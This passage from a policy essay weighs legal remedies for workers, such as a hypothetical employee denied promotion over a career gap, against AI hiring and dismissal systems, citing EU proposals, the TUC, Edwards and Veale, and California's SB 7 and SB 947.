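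A union can use information in ways that Nadia can't on her own. The TUC would give unions the same data about workers that the employer gives to the AI system. Adams-Prassl would give worker representatives a right to bring collective claims and, if the individuals consent, machine-readable data about them. The representatives could then use the data to compare men and women with and without career gaps.

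In most companies this would be less revealing than it sounds. Suppose the system assessed 50 applicants with gaps and recommended 24, and assessed 50 without gaps and recommended 30. The difference is the same 12 points as in Nadia's tests, but the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 50 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50) = 0.19

With a margin of 19 points, the union couldn't tell a real penalty from chance. It would need about 130 applicants in each group for a 12-point difference to exceed the margin. The two groups may also differ in experience or appraisals, and applicants who refuse consent could distort the comparison further.

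Running the system on edited files would avoid these problems. Neither Adams-Prassl's proposal nor Parliament's includes a right to do this. Under Parliament's, workers or their representatives could ask for a review of the whole system if they had a justified concern about bias, but the employer would carry it out. Giving a union access to the system would cost the employer little, and the union would probably learn more from it than from any amount of past data.

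Consultation may also come too late. The Social Europe commentary argues that workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence, and that the Quality Jobs Act should promote collective bargaining over the system's introduction and design. For example, a union and an employer could agree to remove career gaps from every file before the system processes it. That would protect Nadia better than an explanation, without anyone having to understand how the model weighs gaps.

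There is some evidence that involving workers is compatible with efficiency. Social Europe cites an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms, where consultation led to designs that participants or assessors judged to preserve productivity gains and improve job quality. Adams-Prassl describes a program for allocating jobs that BT Group, a telecommunications company, developed with its repair workers. It saved money while letting them keep some say over their schedules. Neither example concerns promotions, where employees compete with each other. A union might also decide that pay matters more to its members than career gaps. For workplaces without a union, Social Europe suggests joint committees and a minimum set of rights for everyone.

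### Proving good grounds without the system

Another remedy would make the system's recommendation irrelevant to whether a decision stands. The employer would have to prove good grounds without citing the system's output, using evidence such as attendance records or a manager's observations. New York City's law on dismissing fast-food workers shows how such a burden can work in general. The employer has to prove just cause and give its precise reasons in writing within five days, and it can't rely on different reasons later.

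This has a clear advantage when the system is a language model, because a company that can't find out why the model recommended dismissal must justify the dismissal without the model or keep the employee. A deadline for written reasons also limits how long the company can search for a justification after the fact, though the recommendation can still influence the manager who writes them.

The remedy can miss discrimination in who gets investigated. Suppose 100 employees have made similar mistakes in their expense claims, and a system picks 20 for investigation, mostly people who have taken parental leave. The company could prove good grounds for disciplining all 20, and nothing in their cases would show that it never investigated the other 80. Someone would still need access to the system, or to records about all employees, to find that out.

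It also suits dismissals better than promotions. Keeping one employee usually doesn't mean turning down another, but only one person can become team leader. The company would therefore have to show why it preferred the successful applicant to Nadia, and courts usually give employers considerable freedom in that choice. Even so, Eva Lang would have to compare both applicants' whole files, which is more than she did the first time.

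### Whether explanation burdens the wrong person

In 2017 the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation was probably not the remedy people needed. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to pursue their rights decision by decision. Giving each of them an explanation can create an appearance of control without changing the system, much as privacy notices do. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties on organisations, such as impact assessments and certification.

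Their objection is especially strong at work, where the person complaining depends on the employer. Nadia has to decide whether to challenge the manager who will write her next appraisal. According to Parliament's resolution, only 18% of people in employment report that their employer has explained its digital technologies in detail. Even a perfect explanation may not remove the harm. As Social Europe points out, a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

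Individual explanations can still be useful. Nadia is the person most likely to know that her 14-month gap was really a job at a sister company, and an auditor who works with averages won't notice the mistake. The better reply to Edwards and Veale is to give individuals enough information to correct facts and challenge criteria, while unions and regulators test the system. Protection from retaliation, which Parliament also recommends, makes both more realistic.

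*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes the European Union's proposed Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI omnibus that postponed parts of the AI Act. The proposal could let employers resist a worker's request for personal data if the worker wants it for something other than data protection, such as an employment dispute. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, writing for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola, and concluded that workers could find it harder to get similar results.

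Nobody can know how a court would have decided those cases under a different law, and the institute is on the union side of the argument. But Nadia's situation shows why the change matters. She would request her file to dispute the decision to refuse her, and under the proposal her employer might deny the request for that reason.

### Employers' objections

In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025), business groups called on Parliament to reject its legislative recommendations, arguing that the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labour law already form a comprehensive framework. Bitkom, a German industry association, also called for rejection.

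Nadia's case suggests otherwise, since neither the AI Act nor the GDPR clearly entitles her to an explanation. The objection is stronger against a new law that only adds another explanation requirement to these two. An employer might then have to answer one question from Nadia under three laws with three different tests. Parliament itself asks for duplication to be avoided, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says it is not yet clear whether any measures will work without adding administrative burdens.

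Costs depend largely on what the law requires. Running the tests is cheap, but choosing the edits, reading a sample of answers and writing up the results require skilled staff, whom a small firm may not have. The law could require vendors to supply a testing tool with the product, require employers to test each version of a system once for common factors such as career gaps, and require individual tests only for people who ask for them. A firm that can't afford even this can have a person read the file and decide.

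The trade-secret objection is weaker than it first appears, because Nadia doesn't need the model's weights to learn how her gap affected the output. If a vendor fears that enough tests would let a competitor copy its product, an independent tester could run them, or a regulator could see the full results while Nadia receives only those about her own file.

The objection to requiring notices about harmless tools is fairer. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which is separate from the federal bill with almost the same name. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems for many kinds of employment decisions. Newsom shared the concern about misuse, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Workers who receive a notice about every scheduling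 program may well skip the one about a system that recommends dismissals.

California's later law, SB 947, addresses this by requiring a notice only after an employer has disciplined or dismissed someone based primarily on a system's output. This exempts the harmless tools, but it also leaves Nadia without a notice. Lawmakers could instead base the duty to give notice on a decision's consequences, and include refused promotions. An employer would then have to give notice when a scheduling program cut somebody's hours by half, but not when it swapped two shifts.
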